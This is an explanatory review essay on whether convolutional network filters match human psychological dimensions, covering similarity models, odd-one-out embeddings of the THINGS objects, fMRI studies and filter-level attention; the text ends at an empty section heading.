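# Do filters in deep convolutional networks correspond to human psychological dimensions, and how can brain data test it?

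## Filters, psychological dimensions and why the choice of axes matters

A deep convolutional network is a computer program for processing images. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, which training adjusts until the program performs some task well, usually naming the main object in a photograph. Neuroscientists also use these networks as models of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition.

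In an older account from cognitive psychology, people represent an object as a point in a space with a few meaningful dimensions, such as size, roundness or colour. Two objects are similar if their points lie close together, and attention makes some dimensions count for more than others. Psychologists have mostly set the coordinates by hand or inferred them from people's judgements, while a network computes hundreds or thousands of numbers directly from the pixels, and nobody chose what any of them should stand for.

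It is an open question whether the filters in a deep convolutional network correspond to human psychological dimensions. Luo, Roads and Love (2020) raised it in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, after building a model in which attention can turn each filter up or down, the way psychologists treat dimensions. They suggested testing this with brain scans of people viewing natural images, as well as with behaviour.

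### What a filter computes

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, that the network slides across an image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. Over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over plain white it is 0, because the two outer columns cancel. The sums from all positions form a map of where the image changes from dark to light, going left to right. Most networks then set the negative values to zero, so an edge with its sides swapped, which scores −3, doesn't show up in this map and has to be detected by a different filter.

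A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue). A filter has a separate grid for each channel, and the network adds the three results into one map. In the networks that *Pay Attention to Convolution Filters* (2019) examines, the first layer turns the three channels into 64 maps. The paper also compares two attention schemes, which bears on what should count as one filter. One scheme has an adjustable attention weight for each output map (64 in all), and the other has one for each grid inside each filter (192 in all). The second scheme did about equally well but took ten passes through the training data instead of five, perhaps because the grids inside a filter work so closely together that separate weights add little.

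Later layers apply the same operation to the maps from the layer before. VGG-16, a fairly simple network used in many comparisons with people and brains, has five blocks of convolutional layers, followed by "fully connected" layers in which every output depends on every input. Its early filters respond to features such as edges and colour contrasts. Filters in later layers combine earlier maps and can respond to textures or parts of objects. The last layer of the fourth block has 512 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. Each filter computes a weighted combination of the maps from the layer below, so whether a single filter captures a pattern depends on the layer. A pattern that requires a mixture of filters in one layer may be captured by a single filter in the next.

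A filter's map has many values, but a psychological dimension has only one per object, so researchers usually average the map over all positions before comparing the two. The average reflects how much of the pattern the image contains, but not where it was. Some networks have this step built in. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) described each image using 1,024 numbers from the final pooling layer of the network GoogLeNet, and 2,048 from another network, ResNet. The alternative is to keep every position as a separate number. *Neural encoding with visual attention* (2020) includes a model that does this to predict brain activity, but the extra numbers made the model larger, so a later layer had to be reduced from 1,024 units to 256.

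A unit is a single output number of a layer, whether a filter's average or an element of a fully connected layer. With 512 averaged filters, each image becomes a point in a space with 512 axes. This seems to be the same kind of object as a psychological space, but with far more dimensions.

### Psychological space

Roger Shepard, the psychologist who did most to establish the spatial account, started from generalization, which is how readily a person who has learned something about one thing expects it of another. His 1987 "universal law" holds that generalization falls off with distance in psychological space, typically exponentially. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) summarize the reasoning in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Someone who learns that one mushroom is poisonous knows that it lies in some region of poisonous things, but does not know the region's size,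 shape or boundaries. Averaged over all the possibilities, the chance that the region also includes a second mushroom drops roughly exponentially with its distance from the first.

Nobody can observe these distances directly. Shepard's procedure for recovering them, multidimensional scaling, starts with a table of how similar people find each pair of items. An algorithm then arranges the items as points in a space of few dimensions so that similar items are close together. Most earlier evidence came from small sets of artificial stimuli, but in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to photographs. They used 120 images each of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 214,200 similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. They added 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people, who rated how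 likely one animal was to have a made-up enzyme given that another did. Four dimensions were enough for an acceptable fit. An exponential curve then related distance to similarity with an average correlation of .96, after correction for noise in the ratings. For the similarity ratings, it fit better than a straight line in all three domains, though more flexible curves fit nearly as well.

This is good evidence that distance in such a space means something, but much weaker evidence that the axes do. If distance is ordinary straight-line distance, rotating all the points about their centre leaves every distance unchanged, so the fit is just as good. In Marjieh and colleagues' plots of the fruits and vegetables, colour formed a clear axis, but it takes a person looking at the plot to pick that axis out, because nothing in the distances sets it apart from other directions.

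### Attention and the choice of axes

Attention is what makes the axes matter. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which dates from 1986, is the standard way to write this down. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), people represent a category by storing individual examples of it and classify a new object by its similarity to those examples. The distance between objects i and j is

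d = [Σ w_m |x_im − x_jm|^r]^(1/r)

where x_im is the position of object i on dimension m, and w_m is the attention that dimension m receives. The weights add up to 1. The exponent r sets the type of distance: r = 1 gives "city-block" distance, the sum of the differences along each dimension, and r = 2 gives ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Similarity is then exp(−c d), where c controls how steeply it falls. The exponential is a convention borrowed from Shepard, and the data have not always favoured it. In a 1988 reply to a critic, Nosofsky reported that detailed fits to identification and categorization data gave a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve instead.

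Suppose two objects differ by 2 on size and by 1 on colour, with r = 1 and c = 1. With equal weights of 0.5, the distance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the similarity is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. If the task makes size important, so that size gets a weight of 0.9 and colour 0.1, the distance rises to 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the similarity falls to 0.15. If colour gets the 0.9 instead, the distance is 1.1 and the similarity 0.33. The similarity changes even though the objects don't, because attention stretches the space along one axis and squeezes it along the other.

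When similarity falls exponentially with city-block distance, the similarities on the separate dimensions multiply, as *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* shows. In the size task, 0.165 for size times 0.905 for colour gives the same 0.15. Two items are therefore highly similar only if they are similar on every dimension that has much weight.

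The next example sets r = 2 and adds a third object to show what happens when the axes are rotated. Object A is at the origin. B differs from A by 2 on size and 1 on colour, and C differs from A by 1 on size and 2 on colour. Under a rival theory, people's real dimensions lie at 45 degrees to the size and colour axes, so that one combines size and colour and the other contrasts them. The table gives the distances from A under each theory.

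| Weights on first and second axis | B, size and colour axes | C, size and colour axes | B, rotated axes | C, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

While attention is even, the theories agree about every distance and no similarity rating could tell them apart. When attention shifts, they disagree about what people can do. Someone with size and colour axes can attend to size and make C look much more like A than B does. Someone with the rotated axes cannot do this at all, because every choice of weights leaves B and C equally far from A. A rotated space with the same distances is therefore a different psychological theory. (With r = 1 the rotation shows up even sooner, since the evenly weighted distance from A to B changes from 1.5 to 1.41.)

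### Separable and integral dimensions

Wendell Garner distinguished between separable and integral dimensions. People can attend to and analyse separable dimensions, such as size and shape, one at a time. Integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, seem fused, and people find it hard to attend to one and ignore the other.

Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, list the tests that distinguish separable from integral dimensions. City-block distance tends to fit similarity data for separable dimensions, while Euclidean distance fits better for integral ones. People sort objects with separable dimensions by one dimension at a time, and objects with integral dimensions by overall likeness. They learn to attend to a separable dimension more easily than to an integral one. When people judge one integral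 dimension and ignore the other, variation in the ignored dimension slows them down, an effect called Garner interference. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* cautions against resting the distinction on Garner interference alone, since "integral" would then be only another name for that result.

Blunden and colleagues point out that the tests do not always agree. Many supposedly integral dimensions fit best with an exponent between 1 and 2, although *Processing bimodal stimuli* recounts Shepard's theoretical argument that it should be one or the other. Some researchers think of the distinction between integral and separable dimensions as a continuum, and practice may move a pair of dimensions along it. The choice of axes can also matter for integral dimensions. Brightness and saturation meet the usual criteria for integrality, yet people still tend to organise colours by those two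 dimensions rather than by some mixture of them.

Some experiments test the axes directly. A long-standing method compares tasks that a person can solve using one dimension ("filtration") with tasks that need two at once ("condensation"). Filtration is easier when the dimensions are separable. *REFRESH*, a paper on dimensional biases in similarity, cites this as one reason why models of categorization need dimensions built into their measure of distance.

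Blunden and colleagues describe a cleverer test, in which Robert Goldstone and Mark Steyvers blended photographs of faces to vary along two invented dimensions. People learned to divide the faces by a boundary across one dimension, then had to learn a new boundary rotated by either 45 or 90 degrees. A 90-degree rotation only requires shifting attention from one dimension to the other, while a 45-degree rotation requires using both together. People did better after the 90-degree rotation, even though it was the larger change, which suggests that training had given them axes they did not have before.

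Other groups did not find this effect with abstract blobs or with a different way of blending images. A later study did find it with blobs, but only by starting people on easy cases and gradually moving to harder ones. When Blunden and colleagues tested 16 people on face blends of the same kind, some pooled the two dimensions into one judgement and others processed them in parallel. So even for one set of images, different people may use different axes, and a network that matched one person's axes could fail to match another's.

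Evidence suggests that attention also stretches the brain's own responses. In *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers*, Zhang, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the direction of moving dots, as cued on each trial. Pairs of stimuli that differed in colour produced more dissimilar neural activity when colour was relevant than when motion was, and the reverse held for motion. When each region was tested separately, this difference was significant in three frontal and parietal areas. A version of Nosofsky's model, in which the weights for motion and colour sum to one, found the effect in all six regions, though the weights shifted less in V4, which specialises in colour and shape, and in MT, which specialises in motion. An artificial network trained on the same task also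 developed the stretching, although it had no built-in attention mechanism.

This suggests that the weights in the formula do more than fit ratings. It does not help much with finding the axes, because the experimenters chose colour and motion in advance and the model-based analysis assumes both. Nobody has a list of the relevant dimensions for a photograph of a kitchen.

### Weighting filters and weighting directions

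Luo and colleagues applied this idea directly to networks. They inserted a layer of attention weights after VGG-16's fourth block, with one weight for each of the 512 filters. A weight of 2 doubles a filter's response everywhere in the image, and a weight of 0 switches it off. Their illustration, which comes from Nosofsky, uses four kitchen objects that vary in size and in albedo (how much light they reflect). Attention to albedo brings a key closer to a silver toaster than to a chopping board or a salt shaker. In the network, the filters take the place of albedo and size. Training the weights for a target such as "cat" raised the network's rate of correct detections, along with its false alarms. Weighting filters is therefore useful, but the study leaves open whether the filters' own axes are the right ones, because it compared this approach with retraining the network's last layer and not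 with weighting rotated mixtures of filters.

The alternative to weighting a filter is to weight a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units that acts as a single line through the space. Peterson and colleagues put the choice in a form that is easy to compare. They model the similarity of images i and j as

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the response of unit k to image i. Each unit gets one weight, so the model can stretch the space only along the network's own axes. A more general version, which they credit to Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum, has a weight for every pair of units. With a symmetric table of weights, that amounts to rotating the space first and stretching it afterwards, so any direction can play the part of a dimension. The obstacle is the number of weights. For a layer of 4,096 units the first version has 4,096 and the second about 8.4 million,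 and Peterson and colleagues had ratings for 7,140 pairs of images in each category. They chose the simpler version to save data and to keep the transformation simple, which is sensible but is no evidence that single units are the dimensions people use. They also allowed negative weights, which Nosofsky's model does not.

### Measuring the brain

Most of the brain data on this question come from functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. For each image, researchers usually estimate the size of that change as one number per voxel, the smallest volume the scan measures. Each voxel pools a very large number of neurons, so its axis mixes their responses before any analysis begins.

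Two datasets come up repeatedly. THINGS contains more than 26,000 photographs of 1,854 types of everyday object, with linked human judgements and brain recordings. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains high-resolution functional MRI data from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between stimuli in two systems. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built a 16-by-16 table of how differently the monkeys' neurons responded to each pair of stimuli and another from the network, then correlated the two. An encoding model is a regression that predicts the responses of each voxel or neuron from a weighted sum of the activity of network units. Neither method, in its usual form, tests whether the network's own axes are special.

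The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much the measurements vary when repeated. Marjieh and colleagues applied a correction based on the same idea. They split the ratings in half at random and divided the correlation between model and data by √(r_dd × r_mm), where r_dd is the agreement between the two halves of the data and r_mm is the agreement between the predictions fitted to each half. If r_dd is 0.81 and r_mm is 1, a raw correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.80.

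### Three claims and three views

The claim that a network matches people can mean at least three things. In what follows, m(x) is the position of image x on a human psychological dimension, such as roundness, and f_k(x) is the averaged response of filter k to that image.

1. A single filter matches the dimension. For some filter k, m(x) is close to a × f_k(x) + b.
2. A direction across filters matches it. For some set of weights v, m(x) is close to Σ_k v_k f_k(x) + b.
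3. The overall geometry matches. Images that people find far apart also lie far apart in the network, whatever the axes.

If a single filter matches a human dimension, then a direction does too, since a direction can put all its weight on one filter. A matching direction need not correspond to a single filter, and it is much easier to find. With 512 filters and 120 images, some set of weights will almost always reproduce any ratings exactly, so a match is meaningful only if the same weights work on new images. If Euclidean distances in the network and human spaces agreed perfectly, one space would be a rotated copy of the other, and every human dimension would be a direction in the network. Real agreement is partial, so a network can score well on overall distances and still lack roundness altogether, if roundness accounts for little of the variation among the images. It can also contain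 a clean roundness filter and score badly, because hundreds of other filters dominate the distances.

These claims lead to three views of how networks relate to people. The first is that single filters match single dimensions, and attention can work in a network much as it does in Nosofsky's formula, with one weight per filter. The second is that the dimensions are directions spread across many filters, and attention weights make psychological sense only after someone finds the right rotation. The third is that networks rely on different image properties, which happen to correlate with the ones people use. For example, a filter for fur texture would separate most photographs of animals from most photographs of tools, and so would a person's sense of what is alive. The two would give nearly the same distances on ordinary photographs and differ noticeably only on something like a fur hat or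 a hairless cat.

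## How human dimensions are measured and where they appear in the brain

Testing any of these views requires a list of the dimensions that people use for photographs of ordinary things. The most influential list comes from a task in which a person looks at three photographs and picks the odd one out, leaving the most similar pair. Nobody tells the person what kind of similarity to use, so the third object sets the context. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, which has more in common with milk. Given a lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

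Zheng and colleagues showed such trios, without labels, to workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The photographs covered every type of object in THINGS. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 1.45 million choices, about one for every 730 possible trios.

### From choices to dimensions

Their method, SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), gives each object one number per dimension, and none of the numbers can be negative. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their numbers:

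S_ij = Σ_f x_if x_jf

where x_if is the value of object i on dimension f. The chance that a person picks i and j as the most similar pair among i, j and k is

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and redness. Milk has values of 1.2 and 0, a tomato 1.5 and 1, and a fire engine 0 and 1.2. The tomato and milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, the tomato and fire engine 1 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the milk and fire engine 0. The formula predicts that 58% of people will choose the fire engine as the odd one out, 32% the milk and 10% the tomato.

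With a dot product, a dimension adds to similarity only if both objects have some of it. Lacking redness doesn't make two objects more similar, whereas in Nosofsky's model their distance on redness would be zero. Zheng and colleagues also tried Euclidean distances, which gave slightly worse results.

To find the values, an algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of all the values, pushes most of them towards zero. Zheng and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on a tenth of the choices, which they had held back. They started with 90 dimensions and discarded those that shrank to almost nothing, which left 49. A typical object has non-zero values on 14 of them.

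The penalty removes surplus dimensions because duplicates make it larger. If two dimensions are identical and an object has a value of 1 on both, they add 2 to the penalty. A single dimension with a value of √2 contributes just as much to every similarity (√2 × √2 = 2) but adds only 1.41. A penalty on the squared values would be the same for both versions and would leave the duplicates in place. The drawback is that dimensions that are similar but distinct may also merge.

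Some of the 49 dimensions correspond to categories, such as animals or food, and others to materials, such as metal or wood, or to visual properties, such as redness. To test SPoSE's predictions, Zheng and colleagues collected about 25 answers to each of 1,000 new trios. Because people disagree, the noise ceiling was only 67.3%. SPoSE was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For a separate set of 48 objects, its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with those implied by people's choices, even though the model had not been trained on any trio containing two of the 48.

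Random starting points can lead to different solutions, so Zheng and colleagues fitted the model 12 times. The fits had between 47 and 50 dimensions. Between any two fits, about 39 dimensions on average could be matched with a correlation of at least 0.8, which left around ten without a close match.

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) tried to make the list more stable. Its method, variational interpretable concept embeddings, estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each value, and the standard deviation shows how uncertain the value is. It replaces the L1 penalty with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which assumes that values come from a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero, a narrow one for objects to which a dimension doesn't apply and a wide one for objects to which it does. SPoSE users have to pick a threshold for discarding dimensions, whereas VICE keeps a dimension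 if at least six objects have values that are very probably above zero.

Over 20 random starts on the THINGS choices, VICE gave an average of 44 dimensions and SPoSE 52. About 87% of VICE's dimensions had close matches in the other fits, compared with 81% for SPoSE. Their accuracy was almost identical (63.8% and 63.7%), but with only 5% of the choices, VICE did far better than SPoSE, which barely beat guessing.

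In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) instead expanded the dataset to 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. They had predicted from the smaller dataset that SPoSE would find about 66 dimensions at this size and that the number would then level off. The most reliable of 72 fits did have 66 dimensions. Some new dimensions were more specific, such as dessert where there had been only food. Others separated properties that the old version had mixed, such as being green and being a plant. Overall accuracy did not rise, but predictions of similarity within categories such as animals improved in seven of eight datasets.

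Hebart and colleagues also gave some people the same trio twice, 16 to 20 trials apart. They gave the same answer both times in about 86% of cases, while the ceiling based on agreement between people was about 68%. Some people may have remembered their first answer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that individuals differ a good deal. The 66 dimensions describe the pooled answers of thousands of people, and perhaps no single person has exactly those dimensions.

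### Are the axes a fact about people or about the constraints?

Dot products don't determine the direction of the axes, just as distances don't in ordinary scaling. If we rotate the two axes in the milk, tomato and fire engine example by 45 degrees, the first becomes (food + redness)/√2 and the second becomes (redness − food)/√2. Milk moves from (1.2, 0) to (0.85, −0.85), the tomato from (1.5, 1) to (1.77, −0.35), and the fire engine from (0, 1.2) to (0.85, 0.85). All three dot products stay the same, so the rotated version predicts every choice equally well.

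SPoSE rules out the rotated version because it gives milk and the tomato negative values. If some objects have only the first property and others only the second, every rotation that mixes the two gives some object a negative value. Sparsity helps when there are no such objects. The absolute values here add up to 4.9 before the rotation and about 5.5 after it, so the L1 penalty would be lower for food and redness even if negative values were allowed.

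This preference depends on which objects are in the collection. Suppose it contained only tomatoes, cherries and strawberries, all with a value of 1 on both food and redness. The penalty for each object would be 2 on the original axes, but only 1.41 on a single "red food" axis. The constraints would then favour the mixture, even though the people judging the photographs might be able to attend to colour alone. The old dimension that mixed green with plant-related may be a real example, since most plants are green. Separating the two took more than three times as much data, and nothing suggests that the way people think about the objects had changed.

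The number of dimensions also depends heavily on the method. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran VICE and SPoSE on choices among 36 foods. VICE found 5 dimensions and SPoSE found 16, with about the same accuracy. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) turned the 4.7 million THINGS choices into a table of pairwise similarities before looking for dimensions. They chose the number of dimensions that best predicted held-out similarities, which was 35. Those 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of new choices correctly, against 64.12% for the published 66. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 66 as the number of dimensions people have for objects, or to mark a network down for having 40.

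The case for the axes themselves is stronger than the case for their number, but it is still indirect. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people could coherently label the SPoSE dimensions. Zheng and colleagues predicted most of the dimensions fairly well from features that other people had listed for each object, with a typical correlation of 0.58. A random mixture of food, metal and redness would be hard to name, so this is some evidence that the constraints lead to psychologically natural axes. The repeated fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only that the same constraints lead to roughly the same answer each time. Like SPoSE, Mahner and colleagues' method forbids negative values, so its agreement with SPoSE is not an independent check on the choice of axes.

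Nosofsky's theory depends most on people's ability to attend to one dimension and ignore another, which the standard odd-one-out task does not require. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) used a variant that comes closer. They assigned 695 students to judge 190 THINGS objects by appearance, by concept and function, or by where one would find them. Given a chick, a parrot and a tractor, for example, a person judging by concept should pair the two birds, while a person judging by location should pair the chick with the tractor.

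Researchers could use judgements like these to test whether changing the weights of the 66 dimensions explains how judgements shift between instructions, and whether it does so better than changing the weights of rotated mixtures of them. Kim and colleagues had a different purpose and compared whole tables of dissimilarities with brain recordings. Their instructions also covered broad groups of properties, so a sharper test would ask people to attend to a single property, such as roundness.

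Until someone does this, it seems best to treat the 66 dimensions as good candidates. The space they span predicts the whole group's choices nearly as well as any model could. The exact axes are a plausible guess that also reflects the constraints and the selection of photographs. For example, *Core dimensions of human material perception* used a similar approach on 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". Researchers can apply the same procedure to a network by having it make the choices, as in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024).

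### The 66 dimensions in brain scans

Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, looked for the 66 dimensions in functional MRI data. Over 12 sessions, three people each viewed 8,740 photographs of 720 types of object, with each photograph shown for half a second. The dimensions came from other people's similarity judgements, so the study tests whether dimensions derived from a group can predict the brain responses of individuals outside it.

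There was an obstacle at the start. The original choices used only one photograph per object, so an apple had one value for redness even if the scanner showed a green one. Contier and colleagues therefore estimated values for each photograph using CLIP-ViT, a network trained on images paired with text. They fitted a regression from the network's final layer to each of the 66 dimensions, then applied it to all the photographs. This improved the brain predictions for every dimension. It also means that what they tested in the brain was a set of 66 directions in a network, chosen to match human dimensions. (CLIP-ViT is a transformer, a different design from a convolutional network, so its success says little about convolutional filters.)

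They then used the 66 values in an encoding model and tested its predictions on sessions left out of the fit. The predictions were best in the lateral occipital and posterior ventral temporal regions, which lie towards the back and underside of the brain and respond strongly to objects. The predictions were also better than chance in early visual cortex, dorsal visual areas and parts of the frontal lobe.

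Each dimension had its own map of weights, and many maps covered large areas. The map for the animal-related dimension reproduced a known pattern of preferences for living and non-living things. A dimension for bugs and other non-mammals had a clearly different map, with no response in the areas selective for faces and bodies. "Grid/grating-related" and "repetitive/spiky" appeared mainly in early visual cortex. Most maps were similar across the three people and broadly similar in a separate dataset, but a few did not replicate well, including those for "hobby-related" and "foot/walking-related". *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* describes another available dataset suited to checking the maps, with scans of four people who viewed 4,320 THINGS images from 720 categories over 33 to 36 sessions each.

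Good predictions from all 66 dimensions don't support one choice of axes over another, because ordinary regression can undo any rotation by changing its weights.

Their measure of sparseness does depend on the axes. It is high when a voxel has large weights on only a few dimensions, and a random rotation would usually spread those weights over many. Sparseness was highest in areas selective for faces and bodies, while early visual cortex responded to a broad mixture of dimensions. This is weak evidence that some of the human axes line up with the organization of the cortex. The evidence would be stronger if Contier and colleagues had compared the real axes with rotated versions, but they used a pool of noisy voxels as the comparison. Some dimensions are also nearly categories, so it isn't surprising that a face-selective area has a large weight on "head-related".

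The comparison with a category model is more informative. Contier and colleagues sorted the objects into 50 common categories, such as clothing and vehicles, and added labels for photographs that contained faces or body parts. For each of these 52 categories, they picked the most closely related dimension. Some categories shared a dimension, so this gave 30 in total. They measured how much variance the two models explained together and separately, relative to the noise ceiling.

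In higher-level visual regions, both models explained the same 19% of the variance in the median voxel, the dimensions alone explained another 10%, and the categories alone explained 2%. In early visual regions, the shared variance was 4%, and the dimensions alone explained another 8%. Contier and colleagues conclude that continuous dimensions account for visual cortex better than categories do. These results support that conclusion, but the dimension values came from a network, CLIP-ViT, that processed each photograph, so they could differ between two pictures of a dog, while most of the category labels could not. Part of the advantage, especially in early visual cortex, may therefore come from visual detail that the network supplied. A fairer test would use human ratings of every photograph, as Contier and colleagues suggest for future work.

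### Similarity judgements and visual cortex do not fully agree

Hebart and colleagues used RSA, which compares overall geometry, to correlate people's similarity judgements with local patterns of brain activity in the same THINGS scans. The correspondence was mostly confined to higher visual cortex, even though the 66 dimensions also predict responses in early visual areas.

The two results are compatible because the methods treat the dimensions differently. An encoding model can give each voxel its own weights, so it can still predict a voxel that responds only to repetitive patterns. RSA, in its usual form, keeps the weights the dimensions have in people's judgements. If being an animal matters a lot for those judgements and repetitiveness matters little, an area that tracks repetitiveness will correlate weakly with the judgements.

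Mahner and colleagues simulated similarity tables with known dimensions and added noise. RSA often missed dimensions that contributed little to the overall table. When they first extracted separate dimensions from the table and tested those, they detected the true ones at considerably higher noise levels. A weak RSA score is therefore poor evidence that a brain area lacks a particular dimension.

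Still, some of the mismatch seems to be real. Peterson and colleagues, in the 2018 journal version of their paper, cite work by Mur and others which found that people's similarity judgements contained detail that could not be recovered from responses in inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral visual stream. Those responses were also more similar to the responses of monkeys than to human judgements. Judging similarity involves knowledge, memory and a decision, and there is no reason to expect all of it in visual cortex. A filter could match a human dimension that has no clear counterpart in a given visual area, or match a visual area in some respect that people ignore when they compare objects.

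Hebart and colleagues found that magnetic recordings of brain activity began to correspond with similarity judgements 80 to 100 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. In electrical recordings, Kim and colleagues found that judgements of appearance matched the early part of the response, while conceptual judgements matched a later part. Judgements about where objects belong mostly overlapped with the conceptual ones. A single functional MRI response builds up over several seconds, so it would blend these stages.

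### Looking for dimensions in the scans themselves

Unlike the studies described so far, which start from people's choices and then turn to the brain, *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) starts from brain activity. It uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 10,000 images per person, and breaks down the activity in each brain region into patterns. A weighted sum of these patterns approximates the region's activity in any scan. Each pattern is a combination of voxels, so it plays the same role in the brain as a direction does in a network.

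To find out what a pattern responds to, Wasserman and colleagues collected the images that produced the strongest response. They used AI models to caption these images and suggest what the images had in common. After removing duplicates, they had a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, and they used a vision-language model to label which concepts applied to which images. They could then score any pattern by how consistently the images with the strongest responses showed a given concept. The patterns they found included ones for open mouths, bent knees and hands holding objects.

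Ten thousand scans per person is not many for this purpose, so the researchers used a network that predicts brain responses from images to generate scans for about 120,000 more photographs that none of the eight people had seen. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each scan from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. The table shows how many of the 1,300 concepts had at least one pattern with a score above 0.5, averaged over the eight people.

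| Source of the patterns | Measured scans only | With predicted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |
| Sparse autoencoder plus independent components | 105 | 250 |

With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the combination in the last row found clear patterns for 18 concepts using measured scans alone and for 58 with the predicted scans added. The best version therefore found clear patterns for fewer than one concept in twenty.

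The sparse autoencoder outperforms single voxels, which suggests that useful axes in the brain are often combinations of voxels. This is plausible because each voxel pools many neurons. But the rows are hard to compare, because a concept counts as found if any one pattern matches it, so methods that produce more patterns have more chances. Each method also uses its own constraint to determine the axes, such as sparsity or statistical independence, so the earlier doubt about constraints applies to the brain's dimensions as well.

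The predicted scans are a bigger problem for comparing these dimensions with a network's filters. When Wasserman and colleagues added them, independent component analysis yielded 207 concepts instead of 11. They checked all their interpretations on measured scans, which guards against patterns that real brains never show. But a brain response can be split up in many ways, and adding predicted scans may still bias the analysis towards a split that fits the network that generated them. If such a pattern later matched a filter, the match could partly reflect a similarity between that network and the one being tested.

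Even the single-voxel result doubles when predicted scans are added, although the voxels themselves don't change. Some of the improvement must therefore come from using the predicted scans to match concepts to patterns, not from finding better patterns. This makes the measured-only column a safer basis for testing filters. The patterns would also need to be linked to behaviour, because a brain region can respond reliably to bent knees even if people never use bent knees to judge which objects are alike.

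## The view that single filters match single dimensions

The simplest way to connect networks with psychology is to treat each filter as a psychological dimension. If filters matched these dimensions, psychologists could apply models such as Nosofsky's to photographs without first extracting dimensions from millions of human choices. The attention model of Luo and colleagues already treats filters this way, giving each one its own attention weight.

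### Attention as a weight on each filter

Every weight started at 1, and the rest of the network stayed fixed during training. Weights could rise without limit but could not fall below 0, because Luo and colleagues assumed that attention in the brain strengthens or weakens responses but does not reverse them. The model could attend to a kind of pattern but not to a place in the image.

Luo and colleagues trained separate weights for 200 target classes at five levels of attention (α). A mistake on a target image counted α, and a mistake on an image from any of the 999 other classes counted (1 − α)/999. With α = 0.001, all classes counted equally. With α = 0.5, the target counted as much as all the others combined, and with α = 1 the others did not count at all.

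They tested the network on ordinary photographs, blended pairs of photographs, and unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. Correct detections and false alarms rose with α in all three tests. Sensitivity measures how well the network tells targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily it reports a target. It was highest at α = 0.5 for ordinary and blended photographs, and at α = 0.999 for the difficult ones. The 512 weights also gave better sensitivity than retraining the network's last layer, which meant learning 4,096,000 weights. In one demonstration, the network classified a photograph of a dalmatian in which many people can't make out any object. Its most probable label was "shower curtain", at 5%. With attention weights for dalmatians, the probability of "dalmatian" was 55%.

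Luo and colleagues suggest that the network may contain many subnetworks, and that attention helps by silencing those irrelevant to the target. This could work even if no filter responded to anything a person would recognise.

Researchers could make the missing comparison with rotated mixtures of filters by rotating the 512 responses at random, applying one weight to each rotated axis, and rotating back. This uses the same number of weights, so if it performed equally well, the filters' own axes would have no special role. If the original axes performed better, the result would be hard to interpret. The responses entering the attention layer are never negative, but the rotated version can produce negative values, which the later layers never received in training. That mismatch might make the rotated version perform worse even if the original axes had no connection to human psychological dimensions.

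Comparing the learned weights with human attention would be more informative. Luo and colleagues expect the features relevant for finding a cat to overlap more with those for finding a dog than with those for finding a truck. Researchers could check whether the overlap between filter weights follows the overlap in what people attend to when they search for the same things.

### What single units respond to

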